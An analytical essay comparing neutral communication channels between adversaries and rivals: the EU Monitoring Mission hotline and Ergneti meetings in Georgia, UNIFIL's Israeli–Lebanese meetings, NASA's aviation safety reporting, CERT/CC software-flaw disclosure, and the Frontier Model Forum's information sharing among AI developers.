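Explosions and shootings made up almost a quarter of the calls in 2012 but only 4 percent in 2016. The increase in early warnings is probably the best sign of confidence. Over the years both sides began to announce manoeuvres, convoys and other activities near the line in advance, and the Mission passed these notices on.

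By 15 September 2022, the hotline had been activated 17,781 times, according to Agenda.ge. From October 2016 to that date, it averaged roughly 2,200 activations a year. The State Security Service counted 374 activations towards Abkhazia and 1,585 towards South Ossetia in 2023, InterpressNews reported.

These totals are weak evidence of how many clashes the hotline prevented. According to the bulletin, more calls could mean more incidents or more willingness to solve them. Most calls concern matters that would never have started a war, such as a stray cow, a blocked irrigation channel or somebody picking jonjoli, a local delicacy, too close to the fence. But these calls keep the line in working order, as the test calls do at Panmunjom, and the officers learn from them how long an answer normally takes.

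### Ergneti continued and Gali stopped

The meetings deal with problems that a phone call cannot settle. Boughani says they helped open crossing points for religious holidays such as Easter, so families could visit relatives and shrines. They also led to cooperation on irrigation. Officials hold separate technical meetings about water, and the hotline carries water-level readings to help farmers on both sides. According to DFWatch, after the 2025 season the hosts credited regular measurements and prompt communication along the Tiriponi canal with preventing disputes.

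The meetings make little progress on harder subjects. In September 2026 the sides again discussed "borderisation", the fences and other barriers that mark the line. JAMnews (2026) reported that Georgia's delegate, Irakli Antadze, described their positions as "diametrically opposed". The participants also lack a shared set of facts. In December 2025 Antadze counted 11 detentions since the previous meeting, while Kochiev mentioned one violation by a Georgian citizen. They may have been counting different things, but the meeting did not produce a common figure.

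A parallel series of meetings took place in Gali, on the Abkhaz side. It stopped from 2012 to 2016 and again in 2018, and has not resumed. The first break began when the Abkhaz authorities declared Andrzej Tyszkiewicz, then head of the Mission hosting the meetings, unwelcome. The second followed a dispute over Georgia's insistence on discussing the killing of Giga Otkhozoria, a Georgian whom an Abkhaz border guard shot in 2016. In 2023 the Abkhaz representatives were almost ready to return, according to the State Security Service, but they took no effective step.

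After the meetings on the Abkhaz line stopped, the hotline kept some contact going, with about one activation a day in 2023. The South Ossetian line had more than four times as many activations that year, as well as ten meetings, three of them technical. Detentions do not explain the difference, since Georgia recorded similar numbers on both lines. JAMnews' *'Foreign intelligence' and 'civil unrest'* gives 37 towards Abkhazia and 36 towards South Ossetia in 2024, and InterpressNews' *State Security Service report* gives 40 and 34 for 2025.

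One explanation is that meetings give the two sides more reasons to use the hotline. An irrigation agreement reached at Ergneti, for example, requires someone to send regular readings. Another is that there is more fence-building to dispute on the South Ossetian boundary line, with 55 cases in 2025 against 3 on the Abkhaz line. Either way, without meetings, the two sides can still use a hotline to deal with a detention, but they don't use it to set a winter crossing timetable.

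### The killing of Tamaz Ginturi

On 6 November 2023 Russian forces shot dead a Georgian citizen, Tamaz Ginturi, while trying to arrest him near the village of Kirbali, according to Civil.ge's *125th Ergneti IPRM Meeting*. The Mission publishes totals from its call log but keeps the contents confidential, so outsiders can judge the channel's response mainly from the meetings that followed.

Georgian delegates demanded at Ergneti in June and December 2025 and in September 2026 that Russia hold those responsible for the shooting to account. Грузия Online's *В Эргнети состоялась 135-я встреча в рамках Механизма по предотвращению и реагированию* reports that they did so again on 22 October 2026, almost three years after the shooting. The hosts can present the demand to Russian officials, but they can't make them produce a soldier or his weapon.

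Georgia kept attending the meetings after Ginturi was killed, and its demands have not made the South Ossetian or Russian participants leave, although a similar demand helped to end the meetings in Gali. The continued meetings have done nothing for Ginturi's family, but they have helped farmers near the line, because delegates who disagree about his death still arrange water supplies and crossing days.

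### Does the channel keep the peace?

The Mission thinks the hotline helps to limit escalation. Boughani calls its contribution to calm and stability its main achievement. The Mission's spokesperson, Klaas Maes, told Kakalashvili that without communication a misunderstanding can escalate into a full conflict, and that shootings are now very rare.

But there are good reasons to expect calm even without a hotline. Russia's forces are far stronger than Georgia's, so a Georgian attempt to retake the regions would almost certainly fail. Russia already controls both regions and can tighten its hold with fences and detentions, which fall well short of war. If neither government wants to fight, the hotline isn't what keeps their leaders from starting a war.

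The Abkhaz line has had no incident meetings since 2018, and war has not returned there either. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the meetings are not essential to peace. It cannot show whether the hotline is essential, because the hotline has run on both lines throughout.

The channel is more likely to matter locally than between governments, because armed men stand close together along the line and may misread what they see. Kochiev complained in July 2025 about drones crossing the line, Civil.ge reported. He has also repeatedly demanded the removal of a Georgian police post near the village of Chorchana, which Antadze says "poses no threat", according to The Messenger. The Ergneti meetings have not resolved the dispute over the post, but they give both sides a regular occasion to argue about it peacefully. The evidence that the channel helps prevent local clashes is stronger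 than the evidence that it prevents war. Caucasus Watch's *130th IPRM Meeting in Ergneti* similarly concludes that the core disputes remain unresolved, but that the hotline and the meetings are among the few such tools still working along the line.

The lack of access limits what the Mission can do even there. A patrol can go and look if South Ossetia reports shots from the Georgian side, but if Georgia reports shots from the other side, the Mission can only telephone and pass on the answer. It also interviews people who cross and studies public information, which gives it a reasonable general picture but won't show who fired in a particular incident.

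### A partial host and the charge of normalising occupation

The Mission calls itself impartial, but the EU sides with Georgia on the status of the breakaway regions. When the EU renewed the mandate for two years from 15 December 2026, with a budget of €51.3 million, Boughani said the EU fully recognised Georgia's territorial integrity, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT (2026). South Ossetian officials have also accused Mission staff of violating their border. They still use the hotline, probably because it helps them get patients transported, water supplied and lost animals returned while conceding little politically.

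The Mission's position in Georgia is less secure than it was, as relations between the Georgian government and the EU have deteriorated badly since 2024. Maes says this has not directly affected the Mission's work. But every extension of the Mission needs the agreement of all EU member states, so a single government could close the channel even if everyone along the boundary line wanted to keep it.

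A more serious objection is that the channel makes occupation easier to live with, and so easier to continue. When Georgia sends identity documents to a crossing point to recover a swimmer, it follows the routine that two neighbouring states would use at a real border, even if the wording is neutral. Falling detention figures can also be misleading. Boughani warns that detentions have declined partly because people are afraid to go near the line. Maes says that humanitarian conditions along the line are getting worse, with people cut off from relatives, graves and farmland.

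Georgia has not lost its legal case by using the channel, though. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in April 2024 that Russia had violated Georgians' rights by creating the dividing line, and in October 2025 it ordered Russia to pay about €253 million to more than 29,000 of them. Georgian officials were telephoning the Mission and attending the Ergneti meetings when the court made both rulings. Boycotting the channel would have made Georgia's protest clearer, but it would also have removed one means of securing the release of the 15 Georgians still in detention at the end of 2025.

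## The UN-hosted meetings of Israeli and Lebanese officers, 2006 to 2026

After the 2006 war, the commander of the United Nations force in southern Lebanon began bringing Israeli and Lebanese officers together in one room, although their countries have no diplomatic relations. Unlike the EU's monitors in Georgia, the UN force had thousands of troops who patrolled up to the boundary and could step between soldiers pointing rifles at each other. But the meetings left out Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement that had fought Israel in the war and would fight it again.

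The UN Security Council created the United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1978. When Israel withdrew in 2000, the UN drew the 120-kilometre Blue Line to confirm that Israeli troops had left. The line is not a border. Israel and Lebanon both had reservations about parts of it but promised to respect it. In 2006 the Council adopted Resolution 1701, which required UNIFIL to monitor the cessation of hostilities and help the Lebanese army deploy in the south.

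### Who met at Ras al-Naqoura

The meetings took place at a UN position in Ras al-Naqoura, on the coast. UNIFIL's commander chaired them, and each army sent senior officers. UNIFIL's *Use liaison and coordination mechanisms to advance mutual interests* calls this the only forum in which the two armies officially met. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNIFIL Appeals to Lebanon, Israel to Address Border Issues* reports that they held their 162nd meeting in 2023. That is an average of one every five or six weeks.

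Lebanon attended the meetings but did not soften its language about Israel. The Lebanese Army's *Tripartite meeting in Ras el Naqoura* (2021) calls Israel "the enemy" four times in its account of a meeting with Israeli officers, and it addresses its appeals to the UN and the international community. The brigadier who led the Lebanese delegation held the title of government coordinator with UNIFIL. Officially, he was dealing with the UN, so he could meet Israelis without implying that Lebanon recognised Israel.

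Between meetings, liaison officers kept the two armies in contact. The United Nations' *Fourteenth report of the Secretary-General* (2010) describes Lebanese officers stationed at UNIFIL's headquarters, a UNIFIL officer at the Lebanese army's southern headquarters in Tyre, and other UNIFIL officers at Israel's Northern Command headquarters. Neither army posted anyone to the other. Israel agreed in 2008 to a UNIFIL liaison office in Tel Aviv, but it had still not opened in 2021.

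### What the two armies settled

The meetings dealt mostly with local matters. The armies agreed where to put visible markers along the Blue Line, which matters because many people cross it by mistake. By October 2010 they had agreed to mark 38 kilometres, and 49 of an estimated 171 markers were standing. UNIFIL had to clear mines before anyone could measure a point.

The channel helped farmers reach land near or beyond the line. In October 2021 the Lebanese army asked for help with the olive harvest. UNIFIL coordinated with the Israelis and sent peacekeepers to three villages so that farmers could cross temporarily. UNIFIL's *Major General Làzaro reiterated Security Council’s call* describes these arrangements as long-standing. The channel also helped return people who had strayed. In June 2010 Israeli soldiers seized a Lebanese shepherd near the line. They released him to UNIFIL the next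 day, and UNIFIL handed him to the Lebanese authorities.

Some messages were incident notifications in the strict sense. In July 2010 shots from an Israeli position crossed the line towards a Lebanese village, and Israel told UNIFIL that a weapon had malfunctioned. In 2021 Israel reported that two of its drones had come down in Lebanon. Lebanon's army then repeatedly refused to let UNIFIL visit one of the suspected crash sites, so UNIFIL could only pass on Israel's report without adding to it.

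Other disputes remained unresolved. Lebanon did not recognise a line of buoys that Israel had laid at sea, and the Israeli navy fired flares and warning shots there several times a week in 2010. At the three-way meetings, both armies raised the need for a safety procedure, but UNIFIL had no mandate to monitor the buoys. Israeli aircraft also kept entering Lebanese airspace despite UNIFIL's protests, including 286 times in about four months of 2021.

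### A tree at El Adeisse, August 2010

On 3 August 2010, an Israeli patrol brought a crane to cut a tree near the Lebanese village of El Adeisse. The tree stood beyond Israel's border fence but on the Israeli side of the Blue Line, in an area where Lebanon had objected to the line's course. According to the United Nations' *Letter dated 11 August 2010 from the Secretary-General* (2010), UNIFIL had contacted both armies before the work began. Leong (2010) adds in *U.N. Treads Cautiously in Probe of Border Firefight* that Israel notified UNIFIL but did not wait for Lebanon's consent.

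UNIFIL asked the Lebanese army not to open fire and proposed that Israel wait a day and let peacekeepers do the cutting. Both armies refused. Lebanese soldiers took up combat positions first and the Israelis followed. A Lebanese soldier fired into the air, others fired within seconds, and the Israelis shot back. Over about three hours the fighting grew to include tank rounds and helicopter missiles. It killed two Lebanese soldiers, a Lebanese journalist and an Israeli officer.

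UNIFIL's acting commander, Brigadier General Santi Bonfanti, was in touch with both commands during the fighting and then decided to fly to the village. UNIFIL told both armies he was coming and asked them to stop all firing, and they did, according to UNIFIL (2010). The request gave each army a reason to stop without conceding to the other.

The next day the Israelis finished their work while Lebanese and UNIFIL troops watched. Officers from both armies attended an extraordinary meeting and renewed their commitment to the cessation of hostilities. They met again on 18 August to speed up the marking of the line.

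UNIFIL also established what had happened, which nobody did after the 2026 mine explosion in Korea. It finished its inquiry on 25 August and reported that both armies had cooperated fully. It found that the Israelis had been about 93 metres south of the line and that the Lebanese army had broken Resolution 1701 by firing first. UNIFIL did not change its conclusions after both armies commented on the report. Lebanon stayed in the meetings despite the finding against its soldiers.

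The channel failed to prevent the clash but probably shortened it. The notice of works reached UNIFIL in time, but the two armies had no agreed rule for what to do if one of them objected. A fixed waiting period might have prevented the clash, since the work on the tree was not urgent. Probably neither government wanted a war, which would have made Bonfanti's request much easier to accept.

### Three days in August 2021

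The second crisis began when unidentified people fired rockets. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2021) describes most of the sequence of events.

| Date | Fire | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Three rockets leave Lebanon, by Israel's count, and two land near a shopping centre in Kiryat Shmona; Israel fires about 80 shells | UNIFIL's commander, Stefano Del Col, immediately urges both armies to stop |
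| 5 August | Israeli aircraft strike three areas in southern Lebanon | Officers of both armies attend a special three-way meeting |
| 6 August | Hezbollah fires 19 rockets, by Israel's count; Israel fires about 55 shells | Del Col contacts both armies again; Hezbollah issues a public statement |

The exchange ended there, and the UN credits the two armies with working closely with UNIFIL to contain it. They met on the same day as the air strikes, which shows how settled the routine had become. At the meeting, Del Col asked both armies to use the forum to look for ways to reinforce security, according to Arab News' *Lebanon condemns Israeli airstrikes along border*, but Hezbollah still fired its rockets the next day.

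Hezbollah's public statement may have done as much to limit the crisis as anything said at Ras al-Naqoura. While Israel was still shelling, Hezbollah announced that it had fired at open ground in response to Israeli strikes on open ground. Israel could partly check this claim. It intercepted ten of the rockets, six landed in open areas, and three fell short inside Lebanon. Like Iran after its missile attack in January 2020, Hezbollah told its enemy that its retaliation was limited, but it did so through the press.

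UNIFIL (2021) said on 6 August that it was using "all formal and informal" liaison mechanisms, but did not say whom the informal ones reached. The formal ones reached the Lebanese army, which could not speak for Hezbollah. Lebanese soldiers arrested four suspects and found the rocket launcher, but the authorities released the suspects pending trial after a decision by the state prosecutor. Israel had already written that it held Lebanon's government responsible for any attack from Lebanese territory, and it complained to the Security Council about the release. Israel's position is reasonable in law, but it did not give Lebanese officers any more control over Hezbollah.

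### October 2023 and the absent party

In the summer of 2023, the UN secretary-general wrote to the Security Council asking it to renew UNIFIL's mandate and commended both armies for their "close cooperation and coordination" with the force (United Nations, 2023). Hezbollah attacked Israel on 8 October, one day after Hamas attacked it from Gaza. The border fighting eventually led to an Israeli invasion of Lebanon and lasted until a ceasefire in November 2024.

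The secretary-general's praise may have been accurate. The two armies had learned to manage incidents between themselves, but the war began with a third party, and a channel cannot restrain a party it does not include. Suppose clashes between two armies make up a third of the dangerous incidents on their border, and a channel defuses nine in ten of those clashes. It then defuses 30 percent of all dangerous incidents. A perfect channel would defuse only 33 percent, so reaching the missing party would help far more than improving the existing link.

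Reaching Hezbollah is hard, however. Giving it a seat would have suggested that Lebanon had two legitimate armies, when Resolution 1701 calls for only one. Israel regards Hezbollah as a terrorist organisation and would have been very unlikely to meet with it. A host can try to reach an absent party by carrying messages privately or by relying on a participant with influence over it. The second method works only if the participant has real influence, and the Lebanese army has been wary of confronting Hezbollah because doing so could provoke a civil conflict.

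A channel to Hezbollah would probably not have prevented its deliberate attack in 2023, just as the Swiss channel did not prevent the war on Iran. At best, a host in contact with Hezbollah could have helped Hezbollah and Israel keep the early skirmishes within limits, as they had in 2021.

### An American chair

The ceasefire of November 2024 brought in a different kind of host, the United States, which had brokered the deal and chaired the committee that monitored it. UNIFIL also took part in the committee. The deal required the Lebanese army to dismantle Hezbollah's infrastructure in the south. Israel pulled most of its troops out but kept five posts inside Lebanon, and in August 2025 the Security Council called on it to leave them.

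The United States is Israel's close ally, so the committee it chaired lacked the neutrality of the older meetings, but the chair had some power over what Israel did next. If Kydd's argument about bias is right, Israel also had more reason to believe the United States than a UN general when told that the Lebanese army had cleared a village. Lebanon had less reason to trust an American chair, but an American chair was the most likely to get Israeli troops to leave.

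The committee covered more than the three-way meetings had. Annahar's *Lebanon’s Technical Military Committee Holds 15th Meeting in Naqoura to Support Stability* (2025) describes a session on 19 December 2025 attended by an American envoy and a UN envoy. Officers discussed military coordination, and civilians discussed reconstruction and the return of residents. Simon Karam, a former ambassador, led the Lebanese delegation, a step beyond sending soldiers to meet the UN. In January 2026 Lebanon's army announced that it had finished removing Hezbollah's weapons caches south of the Litani River. The committee may have helped, but Hezbollah was also weaker after its losses in the war, and Israel accused Lebanon of not keeping its promise to dismantle the group's infrastructure.

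Hezbollah was not on this committee either. In March 2026 it resumed rocket attacks on Israel in response to the American and Israeli war on Iran, and Israel invaded again. The National reports that the committee told UNIFIL that month it had suspended its meetings indefinitely. The United States, which chaired the committee, was unlikely to calm the fighting because it was itself at war with Iran, Hezbollah's patron.

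The United States then turned to direct talks between Israel and Lebanon, which had gone through six rounds by the summer. The talks produced a three-way framework on 26 June, under which Israeli troops would pull back from pilot zones as Hezbollah disarmed and the Lebanese army took control. A third party acceptable to both countries would verify this, and a joint Military Co-ordination Group would eventually keep the two armies out of each other's way. The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* reports that the two sides had applied the framework in some pilot zones but that progress had stalled by November.

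The same article quotes UNIFIL listing "liaising with the parties" among its daily work. The neutral host's liaison therefore outlasted the American committee, though neither could stop the war. The committee had its better results when Washington wanted it to meet and Hezbollah was not shooting.

### Did UNIFIL let Hezbollah arm?

Israel bases its case against UNIFIL on what its soldiers found near the border. It says Hezbollah built military infrastructure there for years in sight of the force and used it to attack in October 2023. In November 2026 the Israeli army reported weapons stockpiles 100 to 250 metres from UN positions, according to Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal*. Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, said Hezbollah had exploited the force's presence. The United States also considers the mission a failure.

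Israel blames UNIFIL's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, for failing to disarm Hezbollah. "My mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah," he told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026). His task was to help the Lebanese army take control. The peacekeepers also point to 17 years of relative calm before October 2023. Lebanon's government blames Israel for continuing hostile acts in the south and says the army needs an international presence beside it while it takes over.

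The defence that UNIFIL was limited by its mandate is correct but incomplete. UNIFIL could not search private property without credible evidence of a violation, and evidence could disappear while it waited. When a house exploded in the village of Shahabiye in September 2010, a standoff with residents kept peacekeepers out until the evening, and somebody probably removed items from the building overnight. Israel said the house had been a Hezbollah arms depot. In the report that described this incident, the UN said it had neither received nor found evidence of illegal arms transfers into UNIFIL's area. In 2021 the UN was still asking the Lebanese army for access to several sites.

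This answers the charge that UNIFIL neglected its duty, but Israel still has a fair complaint. Because UNIFIL could not look inside the buildings, it could offer little reassurance about what was in them, and its reports of finding nothing were weaker evidence than they seemed. It could have pushed harder for access, but at the risk of losing the cooperation its patrols relied on. Hezbollah's supporters already accused it of spying for Israel and sometimes attacked its patrols.

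UNIFIL did its liaison, monitoring and support for the Lebanese army under a single mandate, so Israel and the United States could not end the part they thought had failed without also ending the meetings and liaison work, which had been effective.

### A host that needs renewing

For years the Security Council renewed UNIFIL's mandate twelve months at a time, usually as a formality that began with a letter from Lebanon. It renewed the mandate within weeks of the El Adeisse clash. In August 2025, under pressure from the United States and Israel, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2790, which extended the mandate for the last time, to 31 December 2026. The resolution gives the force a year after that date to leave.

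Lebanon wanted the host to stay and Israel wanted it gone, but its mandate depended on the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. EU governments hold similar power over the hotline in Georgia. Contributors can also tire of paying for a host that looks idle because its channel is working, although the objection to the force in Lebanon was that it had failed.

Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the UN's head of peacekeeping, told the Council in November that the two armies could end up facing each other with no third party between them (Kossaify, 2026, *Lebanese and Israeli forces could be left face-to-face with no third-party buffer*). In June, Secretary-General António Guterres had offered three options for a successor mission, ranging from about 1,980 to about 5,525 uniformed personnel. The largest would monitor the whole line, investigate violations and keep the armies from clashing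 as they move, while the smallest would have little ability to verify anything.

By early December nobody had agreed on a successor, and the parties wanted different things.

| Party | What it wants after 31 December |
|---|---|
| Lebanon | About six more months of some UNIFIL functions, then another force with a UN mandate |
| Israel | Direct coordination between the two armies and no UN force on its border |
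| United States | No extension of UNIFIL and no new cost; perhaps a civilian mission or private contractor |
| Hezbollah | UNIFIL or another UN-mandated force, but no contractor |
| France | A slow withdrawal during which UNIFIL keeps monitoring and liaison |

Israel would prefer to have no host, but Lebanon has rejected direct military coordination. A US State Department spokesperson told JNS, in *France circulating resolution to keep UNIFIL in Lebanon*, that both countries must approve any verifier and that outsiders would not impose the new arrangements. Requiring both countries' consent is a sound principle for choosing a host, but it lets either side veto any candidate.

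France's draft resolution is the only one of these proposals that explicitly preserves the old liaison role. According to Al-Akhbar's unofficial Arabic translation, the draft authorises UNIFIL to handle liaison and coordination between the two armies at the tactical and operational levels, to reduce tension and keep their movements apart. This would be a secondary task while the force withdraws, and the mission would formally begin winding up by the end of 2027. A UN diplomat told The National (*France proposes plan to keep peacekeepers in Lebanon*, 2026) that the draft respects Washington's two red lines, on an extension and on money. The diplomat called the liaison especially important because about 15,000 Lebanese still live in the zone Israel occupies. Many depend on UNIFIL convoys to reach the rest of the country.

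The diplomat said Council members have until 20 December to agree. Without a new decision, the withdrawing peacekeepers lose their general task of monitoring the ceasefire, according to Libnanews' *UNIFIL*, but they may still protect their own staff and convoys and, where they can, help with aid and protecting civilians. The UN could also expand its small group of unarmed truce observers in Lebanon, but this too would need the Council's approval.

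## Neutral hosts inside industries: aviation reports, software flaws and frontier AI

The United Nations force in Lebanon could host meetings only as long as the Security Council kept renewing its mandate. Some industries have found hosts without needing a treaty or a Security Council vote. American pilots send accounts of their own mistakes to NASA, a university centre in Pittsburgh warns software companies about flaws in their products, and the largest AI developers exchange warnings through an association they founded. People in these industries worry less than diplomats about recognising an enemy and more about losing a licence, facing a lawsuit or helping a competitor.

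### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but the industry had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting scheme in 1975 and promised leniency to people who used it. Few pilots trusted the scheme, because the agency asking them to report their mistakes could also suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would put people off, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, a pilots' association, so it asked NASA to act as a third party. In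 April 1976 the two agencies opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it and grants the protection from penalties, and NASA runs it.

NASA knew a lot about flying and had no power over anyone's licence. NASA and the FAA were both part of the federal government, so a host doesn't have to be a complete outsider. Pilots mainly needed the host to be separate from the people who could punish them.

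### What happens to a report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send NASA a report form by post or online, according to its briefing for users. The reporter's name and telephone number go on a separate strip of the form. An analyst with long experience as a pilot or controller reads the report and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.

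Analysts also remove the names of other people and companies, and anything else that could identify them, according to NASA (2021). An airline can therefore learn from a rival's mistake without finding out which rival made it. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to someone who can correct it. NASA also publishes a newsletter and a public database, according to its *program briefing*.

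The FAA may not ask who wrote a report, and NASA may not tell it. But the FAA may learn of a violation in another way, for example from a radar record. It can then still make a finding against the pilot, but it waives the penalty if four conditions hold. NASA includes them in its briefing:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
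- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The stamped strip proves that the reporter met the last condition, so the reporter can claim the protection even if NASA keeps no record of who they were.

This arrangement has drawbacks. Some pilots escape a penalty they deserved, although the five-year condition stops anyone from using the waiver repeatedly. Analysts can't ask a reporter new questions after the identification strip is removed. They also can't use the reports to measure how often something happens, because a pilot who broke a rule has a stronger reason to file than one who only saw a hazard.

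By September 2017 NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and was getting about 7,944 a month, or roughly 95,000 a year. It had issued more than 6,350 alerts, about one for every 230 reports. In 2023 it expected more than 100,000 reports and described the increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but as with the hotline in Georgia, heavier use can mean either that people trust the channel more or that more problems are occurring.

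The system collects reports but doesn't connect people in real time. InvestigateWest reported that when Linda Connell directed it, about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, but staff fully processed only a fifth of them. Connell said the budget had been flat since 1997. Three days is fast enough to correct a misleading chart, but a pilot who needs to warn another aircraft has to use the radio.

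### Passing on word of a software flaw

When someone reports a flaw in a company's software, the company may ignore the warning, threaten to sue, or suspect the finder of wanting money or publicity. Several rival companies may also use the same faulty code, so the first to fix it can reveal the weakness in the others' products.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as an intermediary between people who find software flaws (finders) and software companies (vendors) since 1988. Its guide sums up coordinated disclosure as a process in which the finder keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

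CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how its analysts handle a reported software flaw. They first try to verify the report, and can decline a valid one if the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept it, they contact the vendor, which can log in to a shared platform called VINCE to read and check the details. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a fix if needed. If it doesn't, CERT/CC alerts the companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, sends the vendor a reminder and then makes the flaw public anyway.

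CERT/CC normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, even if the vendor does not reply. It announced this rule in October 2000, while receiving funding from the US Defense Department (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC wanted to balance the public's need to know against vendors' need for time, Government Technology reported in *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, the threat is especially serious or trivial, or the fix requires changing an established standard. Vendors can also negotiate the date.

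### Why vendors answer

CERT/CC can't order a vendor to do anything, so its influence comes mostly from its deadline for publishing a flaw. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a vendor loses 3 if it fixes a flaw, 10 if the flaw is published unfixed, and 1 if the flaw stays secret and unfixed, because a criminal might still find it. Without a deadline, the vendor does nothing. If the vendor is certain that CERT/CC will publish, it fixes the flaw.

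The threat weakens if the vendor expects to talk CERT/CC out of publishing. If the vendor succeeds with probability *q*, its average loss from doing nothing is *q* + 10(1 − *q*), which is more than 3 only while *q* is below about 0.78. CERT/CC can therefore be flexible about dates, but it can't let vendors put off publication indefinitely. The mediator in the model by Hörner and colleagues has a similar difficulty with its threat to withdraw.

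Publishing an unfixed flaw can hurt the vendor's customers, so a host that decided each case separately would be under heavy pressure to wait. With a general rule announced in advance, that pressure is easier to resist, and vendors know that their competitors face the same deadline. Vendors also benefit from answering, because they get technical details early, can correct mistakes before the public sees them, and can have a fix ready when the flaw is published.

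### The Wi-Fi flaw of 2017

This becomes much harder when many vendors share a flaw, as a case from 2017 shows. Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, discovered that an attacker within radio range could defeat some of the encryption protecting Wi-Fi connections. He first wrote to the vendors whose products he had tested. Their answers convinced him that the weakness lay in the Wi-Fi security standard itself and that almost every maker of phones, computers and routers would need to act, so he asked CERT/CC for help.

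| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 14 July | Vanhoef begins to notify the vendors whose products he tested |
| 15 July | He notifies OpenBSD, a volunteer-run operating system |
| 28 August | CERT/CC notifies a broad range of vendors |
| 30 August | OpenBSD releases its fix without explaining what it is for |
| 16 October | Vanhoef and CERT/CC publish the flaw |

The dispute was over OpenBSD, whose leader, Theo de Raadt, objected that volunteers find it discouraging to write a fix and then wait a month to release it. Vanhoef expected at that point to publish around the end of August, so he let OpenBSD release its fix quietly. But the broader notice delayed publication to October, so the fix was public for almost seven weeks before the announcement. Anyone who compared OpenBSD's old and new code during that time could have worked out the flaw and used it against users of other systems.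 Vanhoef later called his decision a bad one and said that OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws closer to the publication date.

OpenBSD's complaint was reasonable because its users stayed exposed to a known flaw while slower companies caught up. But no single date suits everyone when some vendors need a week and others need months. CERT/CC published 49 days after its own notice, close to its normal limit, even though a flaw in a standard would have justified a longer delay.

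Notifying more vendors also makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 vendors independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37 percent. A host can leave some vendors out, but those vendors' customers then have no fix on the day of publication. Vanhoef's penalty for OpenBSD was to give it later notice next time. This is one of the few penalties available to people who can't fine or sue anyone, and it works because vendors want early notice.

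CERT/CC's early funding came from the Defense Department. An unfixed flaw is useful to a military or intelligence agency, so a foreign vendor might wonder who else reads the reports. The publication deadline reduces this danger, but doesn't eliminate it, by shortening the time anyone has to exploit the flaw before it becomes public.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers have an industry body with some of the same functions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum develops good practice, supports safety research and helps its members share information. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby.

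The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board with one representative from each of the six member companies. Most of these representatives work on policy or public affairs, judging by the job titles in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025. If the 2025 revenue all came from fees, members paid an average of $500,000 each. At the Forum's launch, its founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the director and the members' board.

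To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* also asks it to publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* divides what they may share into three categories:

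| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and corrupted training data |
| Threats | Signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act autonomously |

The third category is the most commercially sensitive. A company that warns its rivals that a new model is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks also reveals how far its research has advanced. The agreement therefore limits how recipients may use the information. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the nine permitted uses include improving safeguards, testing models for dangerous abilities and preparing for incidents, all for safety or security purposes. But a rival's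 engineers can't forget what they have read, and outsiders can't check whether they kept to the permitted uses. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* observed that the full agreement was not public, so it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. The commenter also expected company lawyers to approve private sharing more readily than publication, which is probably true.

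### What the members have done with it

In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It used some of the material to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* does not give the number of messages, response times or an example of a warning that a company acted on. CERT/CC's published notices and the call totals from Georgia make those channels much easier to scrutinize.

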